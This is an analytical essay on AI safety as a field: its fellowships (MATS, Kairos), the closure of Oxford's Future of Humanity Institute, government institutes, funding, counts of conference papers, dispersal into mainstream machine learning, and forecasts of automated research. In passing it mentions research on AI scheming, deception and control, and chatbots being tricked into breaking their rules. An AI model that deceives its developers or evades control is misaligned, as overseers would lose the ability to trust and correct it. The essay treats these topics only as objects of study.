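MATS could measure its effect on careers better, and fairly cheaply. Its mentors rank their applicants, so it could compare where the last people to get offers and the first people on the waiting lists are working two years later. The two groups should be similar enough that any large difference would probably be due to the programme.

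Alumni value the credential almost as much as the training. In an analysis of MATS' 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill. Another 30 answers mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. According to the analysis, the survey overrepresents successful alumni, but a fellowship, like a degree, evidently helps assure employers that someone is good.

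### Kairos and the rush to recruit

Kairos works at an earlier stage, mainly with students and other newcomers. Kairos (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years. It had three staff in January 2026, has 12 now and wants 18 by the end of the year. It supports organisers of university groups and runs SPAR, which it describes as the largest research training programme in AI safety. SPAR's latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expects to accept well over 500 people.

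Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. An AI agent searched for them and staff checked each case. That is a small number compared with the 500 people in a single round, but much of the growth is so recent that few participants have had time to find jobs.

Kairos used to think that its most promising participants would need one to three years to start doing useful work. It now thinks they need five to nine months, mainly because people feel more urgency, and it mentions some who drop out of university to work on AI safety. This makes sense for someone who expects the next couple of years to be critical, as Kairos does, but it is likely to leave the field with fewer people who can become professors.

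Readers of the announcement raised sensible worries. One feared that Kairos was taking on too much and might end up with an organisation it could not control. Another asked whether more safety researchers would simply help AI companies move faster. Only one of the 72 people in MATS's 2024 survey said they worked on making AI more capable, but safety research can also help a company sell its models sooner.

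### What the fellowships lack

MATS is independent of the University of California at Berkeley and cannot give its fellows a degree or a student card. AI safety organisations know what a MATS fellowship is worth, but a university's appointments committee may not, and people without a doctorate can rarely become professors and supervise doctoral students. The fellowships can therefore keep filling the field's junior jobs without producing any of its professors.

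They have no common curriculum either. At MATS in autumn 2026, one stream studied AI systems that scheme, and another studied how to stockpile protective equipment against engineered pathogens. Mentors should be free to choose projects, and the programme does run workshops and seminars for everyone, but two graduates of the same cohort may have read few of the same things. American medical students, by contrast, had a shared bioethics textbook within a generation of the field's beginning.

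A more immediate problem is that newcomers have too few people to learn from. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a lack of senior researchers able to supervise juniors was holding organisations back. Kairos has argued that the biggest gap is now in generalists, who can start and run projects. Both may be right, since a twelve-week programme can find promising beginners much faster than anyone can train them to supervise. A doctoral student has years to learn to supervise, usually under someone with a permanent job.

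### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

If what fellowships lack is a university post, it matters how well universities protect the people who hold one. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed even though it had a famous host university, a director who had written a bestseller and, eventually, plenty of money.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 as a three-year project. In its early years it had only three paid researchers besides the director, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its researchers. They sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. AI became a major subject when a chapter Bostrom was writing on it grew into his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for Oxford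 doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology.

In 2018, Coefficient made the institute a grant of £13.3 million. The donation that funded it was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. The institute never spent a large part of the grant. The faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and in 2020 it froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Senior researchers and many junior ones left. In late 2023, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

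The BCL had a university that tolerated it and lost its money. The Oxford institute had the money and lost its university.

The institute's short contracts made it easy to close. Sandberg explains that Oxford finds it nearly impossible to fire anyone, so the institute hired researchers for two or three years and offered perhaps 30% of them an extension. This let it take chances on unusual people, but it also let the faculty shut the institute without firing anyone, by waiting for the contracts to run out.

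Umpleby thinks established disciplines feel threatened by fields that cut across them, and this fits part of the story. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline lay outside philosophy, and that appointment panels pushed the institute towards conventional academic work. But most of his complaints are about slowness, which a faculty can cause without feeling threatened. One administrator invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

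He also blames the institute for neglecting university politics, misjudging how its messages would sound to other parts of Oxford, and keeping its informal ways for too long as it grew. So indifference and mutual irritation may explain what happened as much as rivalry does.

The faculty might well tell the story differently. Sandberg admits that his history is not unbiased, and the Future of Humanity Institute wrote its own closing statement, in which it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Ough's journalistic account, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, quotes the same phrase. There is therefore much stronger evidence that a faculty can close such an institute than there is about why this one did.

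The institute's largest team had already left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. Allan Dafoe had set up the team in 2017 to study the governance of AI. After leaving, it became a non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is still running. The research did better outside the university, at least while donors were willing to fund it.

### Government institutes

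A government can keep an institute going for decades without a donor, but it can also change the institute's purpose suddenly. British ministers set up the AI Security Institute inside a government department. It grew out of a taskforce for which the government had announced £100 million. In February 2025 it changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and put more weight on crime and national security. Because no Act of Parliament created the institute, a minister could close it or redirect it again without needing Parliament to repeal one.

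The American institute has fared worse. The Biden administration created it within NIST, the government's standards agency. The Trump administration announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that it would turn the institute into a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its job still includes evaluating frontier models, but its name no longer includes the word "safety".

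NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts CAISI's funding at $11 million and proposes $28 million for 2027. The extra money is meant to speed up innovation and promote the adoption and "marketplace dominance" of American AI. IFP, a Washington think tank, gives the current operating budget as $15 million. By either figure, the American government spends less each year on its main centre for understanding advanced AI than Coefficient is giving Kairos, which had three employees in January. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation to make CAISI statutory, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

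A June draft of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the centre a legal basis by amending a 2020 law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that this would partly protect the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. It might also help the centre attract staff, who would have less reason to fear for their jobs.

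Such a law would protect the centre better than it would protect AI safety. The draft's stated aim is to keep the United States in the lead in developing and evaluating AI, and a director could pursue that while doing very little about catastrophic risks. Congress could also cut the centre's budget without repealing the law, and the BCL's experience with the Mansfield Amendment shows how much damage a loss of funding can do.

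Outsiders also need to see the results. In June 2026, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials asking for CAISI to resume publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An agency that tests models but keeps the results to itself may inform the government, but it does little to help researchers elsewhere agree on what counts as a good test.

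### Non-profits as employers

Non-profits avoid many of these difficulties. They don't need approval from a faculty or minister to hire a lawyer, a biologist or someone who left university without a degree. Some, such as METR, are sizeable, and several offer jobs with no fixed end date. MATS says a tenth of its alumni have helped found organisations, so the number of non-profits is likely to grow.

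These organisations can disappear as quickly as they arise. ARC, Redwood and METR did not exist in 2020. MIRI is much older, but the researchers it dropped in 2024 had no tenure. MATS describes itself as turning from a "small, scrappy team" into a "durable institution". It plans to fill more than 40 posts in a year, but that growth won't make its next grant any more certain.

### What it would take to close each kind of body

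The ratings below are inferences from these cases. "Institutes" means centres inside universities, like the one at Oxford.

| Kind of body | Long-term posts | Students | Agreed problems and teaching material | Own ways of judging work | Several sources of money | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral centres | For professors | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly UKRI | Failing to win new funding |
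| Institutes | Few | Some | Partly | Partly | Varies | A faculty that stops renewing contracts |
| Fellowships | No | Hundreds a year | No | Through mentors | Few | The loss of one or two large grants |
| Government institutes | Some | Few | Partly | Partly, often in private | No | A minister's decision, or a budget cut |
| Non-profits | Some | Through fellowships | Partly | Partly | Varies | A board's decision, or the loss of a main donor |

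AI safety has all of these at once, and no single decision could close them all. That is an advantage over cybernetics in 1970, when America had little besides the BCL. But AI safety's students are mainly in the fellowships, while the most secure posts are in the universities. Wundt had both students and a secure post in Leipzig, which is how his students came to hold so many chairs.

Donors could bring the two closer together by endowing professorships in AI safety. Investment returns fund an endowed chair, and the university normally has to fill it again when the holder leaves. If a chair costs $5 million and the investments pay out 4% a year, for example, it would receive $200,000 a year indefinitely. The money that Kairos will spend in two years would endow ten such chairs.

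There are good arguments against doing this on a large scale. A new professor might take five years to produce the first doctoral graduate, which is too late if the critical period is the next two years. Sandberg, though sorry to see his institute close, also warns that organisations may lose their mission and keep using resources that others need. But ten chairs would cost less than 3% of what donors expect to give AI safety in 2026, and they would be valuable if advanced AI is still dangerous in 2045.

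Donors who endow a chair should settle in advance which department it belongs to and who chooses the next professor. Oxford accepted £13.3 million for Bostrom's institute, but the faculty still controlled whom the institute could hire and how fast.

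## Is AI safety already dispersing into machine learning and policy, and would that be a loss?

About five in six of the AI safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences in 2026 came from people with no visible link to the field's own institutes, fellowships or funders. This may just mean that the subject has become popular, but that wouldn't rule out dispersal, since cybernetics was also popular while engineers were adopting its ideas about feedback and dropping its name.

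### What the big conferences publish

A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, have accepted since 2019. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, and put 2,328 of them (4.2%) under AI safety. The fairly narrow definition centred on advanced models and the danger that they pursue the wrong goals. It left fairness, truthfulness and the reliability of ordinary systems to other categories.

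| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences more than quadrupled in size, so the share of safety papers is a better guide than the number. That share rose about 25-fold, mostly after 2023. The missing NeurIPS papers probably make little difference, because the three conferences have had similar shares.

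The compilers then searched the papers' full text for a list of AI safety groups, programmes and funders. These organisations had a part in five of the nine safety papers in 2019 (56%), and in 150 of the 954 with available text in 2026 (16%). Their output grew thirtyfold, but their share fell by more than two thirds because the number of papers from everyone else rose from four to 804.

The 2019 figure is a poor starting point because it rests on nine papers, and one paper more or less would have moved it by 11 percentage points. Comparing 2026 with all the earlier years combined is more reliable. Across all eight years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a link to a tracked organisation. Excluding 2026 leaves about 450 of 1,350, or a third, so the share in 2026 was about half the earlier average.

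The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, but including them would raise the 2026 figure only to 17% or 18%. It would also have missed any new organisation not on the list. But the list is generous, since it includes Google DeepMind and Mila, a large academic AI institute in Montreal. MATS led the most papers (48), just ahead of Mila (46).

Coefficient Giving, under its old name, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next most acknowledged philanthropic funder appears in ten. Coefficient Giving dominates the field's philanthropy, but about 95% of the papers examined don't credit it. If it stopped making grants, most of this research would presumably continue.

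### Popular topics and rare ones

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) made a similar count across 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% and overtook the share on ethics in 2025. The same topics also dominate both counts.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva's ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
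|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended) | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that know more than their supervisors) | 164 | 113 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
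| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Control (preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it) | 9 | 2 |
| All safety papers, including other topics | 2,328 | 2,182 |

The first four topics account for 73% of the safety papers at the three conferences. Agent foundations, the theory that MIRI pioneered, had 27 papers in eight years, or 1.2%.

The small numbers are much less reliable than the large ones. Both counts used DeepSeek models and cover many of the same papers, yet one found five times as many papers on dangerous capabilities as the other. The count of three conferences also covers 2019 and most of 2026, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Silva also ran samples through a second company's model. The two models agreed closely on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance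 and 1 is perfect agreement, but they scored only 0.46 on whether that concern was central to the paper.

The growth looks much smaller under a broader definition of safety. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper about neglected AI risks, put safety at about 12% of papers at a similar group of conferences in 2025, up from 9% in 2022, while the narrower count rose from 1.0% to 6.1%. Some of the apparent newcomers may therefore have already worked on robustness or harmful content and then turned to language models, or may now describe much the same work in newer terms. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two counts use different conferences and categories.

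Conference counts also leave out forum posts, workshop papers, preprints and company reports, which matters most for the rare topics. Control has only nine papers, although it is Redwood Research's main subject, so more than a few dozen people may have worked on agent foundations even though it has only 27. But the low count does mean that almost none of the machine learning researchers who have taken up safety have worked on agent foundations.

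### More people in policy

The September 2025 estimate of technical researchers at the frontier labs also covered the rest of the field. It counted about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, 500 of them in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same researcher's estimate for 2022 was 400, of whom 100 were non-technical. By these estimates, technical staff doubled in three years, while non-technical staff grew fivefold and went from a quarter of the field to nearly half.

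Governments account for part of this. The European AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI, none of which existed in 2022, have 85 of the 489 people on the non-technical list. The number of academics who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

These figures are rough. The researcher listed organisations and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety, so the count leaves out professors who study the subject but don't belong to a safety group. Readers pointed out that Chinese institutes were largely missing. The non-technical list included policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. It also included 25 people at one British research centre, though a member of staff there thought perhaps a quarter of the work concerned advanced AI. Some of the apparent growth since 2022 may come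 from a more thorough search.

Nobody seems to have repeated the estimate for 2026, and the more recent signs are indirect. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that, according to LinkedIn's chief executive, advertisements for AI safety jobs rose by 91% in a year. But its examples include an Anthropic analyst who enforces rules on child safety and a Google strategist for children and families. Such jobs are worth doing and belong to AI safety on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad conception, but they are some way from the questions that MIRI started with.

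Political funding for AI safety has also grown. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that political committees favouring AI safety became a major source of campaign money before the American midterm elections. Leading the Future, their main opponent, had started with more than $100 million but received no new donations in the third quarter. This is good evidence that voters and donors care about AI safety, but it doesn't show whether anyone is researching it.

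### How to tell dispersal from growth

Suppose specialists write 50 of a subject's 100 papers. Ten years later, they write 150 and outsiders write 850. In a second subject that started the same way, most of the specialists have retired by then, so those who remain write 15 papers and outsiders write 85. The specialists' share falls from 50% to 15% in both cases, but only the second subject is losing its specialists.

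AI safety looks much more like the first case, since the tracked organisations' output has grown thirtyfold. But this growth doesn't rule out dispersal, because specialists can publish more each year while abandoning their original questions. A count of papers on feedback in 1961 would have made cybernetics look extremely healthy. Three other measures would be more informative.

| Measure | What growth would look like | What dispersal would look like |
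|---|---|---|
| Citations between groups | Newcomers and the older community build on each other's results | Newcomers use the methods but ignore the problems they were meant for |
| Whether newcomers stay | Many publish on safety again within two or three years | Most publish once and go back to their old subject |
| Founding questions | Each keeps several people who work mainly on it | The specialists leave and nobody replaces them |

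The first would be fairly easy to find out. The data from the 2026 count have been published, along with a suggestion to check whether papers from safety organisations cite outside papers. It would be just as useful to check whether outside papers cite theirs.

There is a little evidence on the second measure. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. Only 22% of their 20,690 authors appeared on more than one of the papers. Similarly, most guests at the Macy conferences came only once. But many of these authors had had little time to publish a second paper since their first, and student authors in any subject often leave research. A proper test would follow everyone whose first safety paper appeared in 2023 and compare them with people who entered, say, computer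 vision that year.

Roytburg and Miller also mapped who writes papers with whom, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90%. They conclude that contact between the two groups depends on a few people, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the groups, but the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors. The same method could show whether safety researchers are becoming more or less separate from machine learning as a whole, which matters more for dispersal.

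The third measure is the most important, and nobody has good figures for it. Getting them would require listing the founding questions and the people who spend most of their time on each. For some questions, the list of people would probably be short enough to compile in an afternoon.

### Absorption as success

A separate discipline of AI safety would be of little use if the people who build AI ignored it. They choose how to train a model and when to release it, so a method they adopt does more good than a better one that is only discussed on a forum.

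Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example so far of a safety idea dispersing into machine learning. People compare a model's answers, and training then rewards the kind of answer they prefer. The method, for which Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2017 paper led by Christiano, has since become a standard way to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. Its use no longer depends on a safety community, just as the use of thermostats no longer depends on cyberneticians.

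Mainstream machine learning has also become a good place to do safety research. *You should go to ML conferences*, a 2024 forum post addressed to alignment researchers, counts about a third of that year's ICML best-paper awards as relevant to safety or alignment. It estimates that a visitor can learn two or three times as much there about making current kinds of AI safe as from LessWrong and similar channels, although more of the material is irrelevant. The estimate is a personal guess, but it comes from someone familiar with both.

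In 2026 outsiders wrote more than five times as many safety papers at these conferences as the tracked organisations did. Even if most of the outsiders' papers are only loosely relevant, the rest may well exceed what the safety community could have produced alone.

Medicine also offers some evidence that a profession can absorb a field's questions without neglecting them. European doctors kept control of medical ethics while American doctors left it to bioethicists, and few people would say that European medicine has done without ethics. But doctors treat patients who can complain, and courts and governments watched what doctors did. Absorption works less well when a profession has no particular reason to take up the questions.

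### The questions that builders leave out

*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a post on the Alignment Forum, states this worry as a general argument. Some safety problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand them. These leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while such a problem is clearly unsolved. Other problems are obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may go ahead without a solution. The companies building AI will therefore work on the legible problems anyway, so outsiders should work on the rest or explain them well enough that leaders take notice.

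The post goes further and says that work on legible problems may do harm. If those problems are holding back a release, solving them brings it forward and leaves less time to solve the others. On this view, training on human feedback was a mixed blessing, because it made chatbots good enough to sell without settling whether it would work on systems smarter than their supervisors.

The stronger claim depends on leaders waiting for solutions, and often they don't. People have been able to trick chatbots into breaking their rules for as long as companies have sold them, and hundreds of papers on red-teaming have made the problem very legible, but companies released the chatbots anyway. If a known problem doesn't delay a release, solving it can't make the release happen much sooner.

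Christiano has offered a different reply, which the post summarises. Solving an obscure problem may require solving an obvious one first, so researchers may have to learn to align today's models before they can align much more capable ones. That is a good reason to start with the easier work, but the argument depends on somebody still being there to take up the harder work. A department or company that came for the easier problems may not be interested in the harder ones.

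The weaker claim, that builders will neglect obscure questions, fits the evidence better. Interpretability lets researchers publish measurable results on existing models, which agent foundations rarely does. There are 657 papers on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a "postmortem" on the field, makes the same complaint, comparing researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. It says that the hope of alignment maturing into a field with a shared framework and faster progress is "basically dead".

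That verdict is too harsh. A researcher who helped organise one of the few conferences the post praised thought such a sweeping dismissal silly, and called mainstream work on overseeing AI systems vitally important. The three conferences have 164 papers on scalable oversight, which concerns supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, so at least one of the hard questions has moved into the mainstream with some success.

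A field can also come to neglect a question without outside influence. A comment on *The Field of AI Alignment* attributes part of the neglect of agent foundations to MIRI. MIRI had pioneered the subject, so when it "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that the whole approach was hopeless, without any involvement from ordinary machine learning researchers. A wider range of employers might even have protected the subject, because one institution's pessimism would have had less influence.

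### What it costs to rediscover an idea

Cybernetics suggests that work on neglected questions may later be reinvented. Umpleby's example is the Santa Fe Institute's work on complex systems. He regards the conferences on self-organising systems in the early 1960s as a forerunner of that subject. One of them, held near the University of Illinois in 1961, led to an invitation that brought Ross Ashby to the university from England.

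But he says elsewhere in the same history that the institute based its simulation methods on ideas about self-organising systems, so this can't all have been reinvention. Researchers may have learned the ideas at second or third hand without knowing where they came from. That is unfair to the cyberneticians, but it wastes much less work than starting again.

Even if complexity science did reinvent ideas from cybernetics, that would have delayed it by only some years, and nobody was in danger in the meantime. In AI safety, a delay could itself be harmful, because an idea about how a highly capable system might deceive its developers is much more useful before they build one than afterwards.

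Simple ideas can take surprisingly long to come back. One reader of *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* quotes Yudkowsky on backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. It uses calculus that many first-year students know, yet by his reckoning researchers took seventeen years to reach it after Minsky and Papert's 1969 book discouraged work on neural networks. The mathematics can hardly explain the delay, so probably few people were still looking for such a method.

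### Would the science be better without the community?

Some critics would welcome dispersal because they think a small, close community does worse science. A 2025 paper, described in Transformer, compares research on scheming with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were sincere but sometimes read too much into what the animals did. People who already believe that AI systems may turn against us could make the same mistake when a model produces a suspicious sentence. If more of the people studying scheming did not hold this belief, they would be quicker to look for an ordinary explanation.

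Silva's criticism is about which harms the field notices. Only 11% of the safety papers in that count mention harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Low numbers are to be expected, because Silva had told the classifier to put most work on social bias under ethics. But that definition doesn't fully explain the result. Several papers found that toxicity filters and alignment training, which are safety measures, treat speakers of African American English worse, and those papers too described the harm as an ethical problem rather than a safety failure.

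A safety measure is poor if it works badly for millions of people, and safety researchers who never talk to anyone in AI ethics are likely to miss this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want safety and ethics researchers to work together much more closely for similar reasons. A field's boundaries affect what its members read and which experts politicians invite. Roytburg and Miller suggest, among other things, shared tests in which a model must both resist attempts to make it misbehave and treat different groups fairly.

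But the dispersal now taking place won't bring those benefits. In Silva's count, 97% of the safety papers appeared at machine learning and language processing conferences, and only 63 papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. Almost 94% of the safety papers relied on automated scores, and about 1% involved studies of people. Safety researchers are moving towards colleagues who share their habits of measurement. Those colleagues may well catch technical mistakes, but they are no more likely than the old community to ask an ambulance crew or a benefits claimant how a system works in practice.

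A field can let outsiders in without dissolving. Bioethics took in lawyers, doctors and theologians and kept its own institutes and journals. AI safety could invite more criticism and still pay some people to keep working on its founding questions.

So dispersal would be a loss for only part of AI safety. Red-teaming, alignment training and most interpretability research would continue in companies and computer science departments, probably with more people and better criticism than before. The work lost would be on questions that don't help sell a product and rarely produce scores that conferences can use to rank papers. Some of these questions may have only a few dozen people working mainly on them, so a modest number of departures could end that work, as the departure of a few cyberneticians did at Illinois.

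### If AI soon does the research

All this assumes that human researchers will still be doing the work for some years, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. On 10 November, all the members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development considerably. They mean the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers but no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

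Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. From this estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

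In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. The member who expected the fastest progress then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. That forecast moved so far in one autumn that it might move back. But it moved because of an estimate of something already happening inside a company, so it would be unwise to plan as if 2027 were far-fetched.

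The forecast is a serious objection to funding degrees. A doctoral student who started in autumn 2026 will finish around 2030. Suppose there is a 30% chance that human safety researchers will still be needed then. To be the better use of money, the doctorate must do more than three times as much good in that case as the same money spent on research now. Some training may meet that standard, but much of it won't.

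This objection is much weaker when applied to training people quickly. In 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider, Beth Barnes says METR can raise the money it needs but a shortage of people holds it back. METR had 35 staff at the time, and she wanted many times more. It was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Someone who can be useful in six months is worth more if time is short.

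The forecast also assumes that nobody slows down, but some companies may already be doing so. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, links to reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI has joined Anthropic's call for a slower pace. Two weeks is a short wait, but Lifland and colleagues themselves want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The more successful such a pause was, the more useful it would be to have people trained to use the extra years, so anyone who campaigns for one has a reason to keep some students in training.

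Even if AI systems do most of the research, somebody has to decide whether to believe the results. A computer can check a proof, and a benchmark can rank two training methods, so people can safely leave much of that work to machines. No such test shows whether a theory of goal-directed systems describes the right danger. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of neglected questions, includes whether AI will be good enough at philosophy to help with safety research. A company in a hurry might accept a confident wrong answer because none of its staff knew enough to object.

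Automation could also greatly reduce the time and effort needed to study neglected questions. An AI system can quickly read every post on the Alignment Forum and spend a week on agent foundations without finding a supervisor or committing to a career in the subject. Builders would then have much less reason to neglect such questions. But someone would still have to know that the question existed, ask for the work, and have enough authority to delay a release if the answer was bad.
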